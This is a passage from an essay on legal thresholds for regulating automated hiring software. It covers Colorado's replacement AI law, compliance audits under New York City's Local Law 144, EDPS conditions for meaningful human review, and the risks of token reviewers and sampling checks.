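Colorado's threshold is probably the lowest of the four, because a tool can materially influence a decision even when a person reads every file. National Law Review explains that a tool does this when it plays a meaningful role in the decision. That definition would cover the 480 and quite possibly the 20, since the recruiter saw them in ranked order.

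Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a likely response to federal pressure, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The new law focuses on transparency and on what companies must disclose after an adverse outcome. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the state's attorney general must clarify those disclosures by January 1, 2027. The law's start could still be delayed because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the AI company xAI has a legal challenge pending.

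### What New York employers disclosed

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a threshold for hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found bias audits for 18 and notices to applicants for 13.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that theirs fell below the threshold. Employers make that judgment privately, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a lawful omission from a violation.

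Officials also had trouble identifying violations. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The threshold depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which is hard to determine from a company's website.

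### What a reviewer needs

If duties depend on whether a person was really involved, someone has to define real involvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, addressed this in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The paper does not interpret the law, but it proposes, as a useful default, that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the system's user should treat it as if it decided alone. This is close to the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment.

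The EDPS, drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The recruiter with 500 applicants may well lack the information to evaluate the ranks if the software shows them without reasons.

From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm at Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but in practice they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

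Intentions are the hardest condition to write into law. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Having the authority to correct a biased system did not lead them to do so. Like Green's critique, this gives reason to doubt that a human reviewer will protect the person under review.

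The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how far reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like a low override rate, that figure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove automation bias. The EDPS also suggests reviewers could record their own assessment first, as in Grant Thornton's trial.

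Airports test screeners more directly with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss. An employer could similarly slip a few plainly unsuitable fictional applications into the top 20. This would test whether the recruiter reads critically, but it wouldn't identify good applicants further down the list.

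The employer could have a recruiter read a random sample of 40 of the 480 applicants outside the top 20. If 12 of the 480 are as good as the people in the top 20, the recruiter has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, which makes the sample a reasonable check on the software. But on average the recruiter would find only one, and the other 11 would still lose their chance. The EDPS makes the same objection to sampling in general. Sampling can expose a faulty system, often after the harm has happened, but it does little for the individuals outside the sample.

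### Token reviewers and trivial tools

If a law exempts any decision that a person helps make, employers have a reason to spend as little as possible on that person's review. Glancing at each of the 480 applications for ten seconds takes 80 minutes and costs about $53 at $40 an hour. Reading each one for five minutes takes 40 hours and costs $1,600. If both count as human involvement, few employers will pay for the longer review.

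A ten-second glance at a file doesn't satisfy laws that use words like "meaningful", and the software's logs could reveal it by showing how long each file was open. But a reviewer can keep a file open for five minutes and still defer to the score. To detect that, a regulator would need to see what reviewers decide when the score is wrong or hidden, and none of these thresholds requires employers to collect that evidence routinely.

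The opposite approach, regulating every tool that affects the outcome, would cover too much. If the recruiter reads only the first 20 applications, even an inbox that sorts by arrival time determines who is considered. The inbox may influence the result as much as the ranking software does, yet few people would want it audited for bias. Applicants would also learn to ignore notices if they received one for every such tool.

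How much software influences a decision is a poor test by itself for how strictly to regulate it. The AI Act's profiling exception adds a better test, which is whether the software evaluates a person. Inboxes and scheduling tools don't, so light regulation is reasonable for them. Software that scores people and leaves most of their files unread does, and the danger of a token reviewer there seems greater than the burden of regulation. Duties for such software should depend on what it does, as they do in the AI Act, because if adding a reviewer removes a duty, many companies will add one to avoid it.

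Stricter rules for AI could push employers toward cruder methods. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, so an employer could avoid it by replacing ranking software with a filter that automatically rejects everyone without a degree. That filter might exclude more good applicants than the software did. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of any kind, even a one-line spreadsheet formula, could still apply to the filter.
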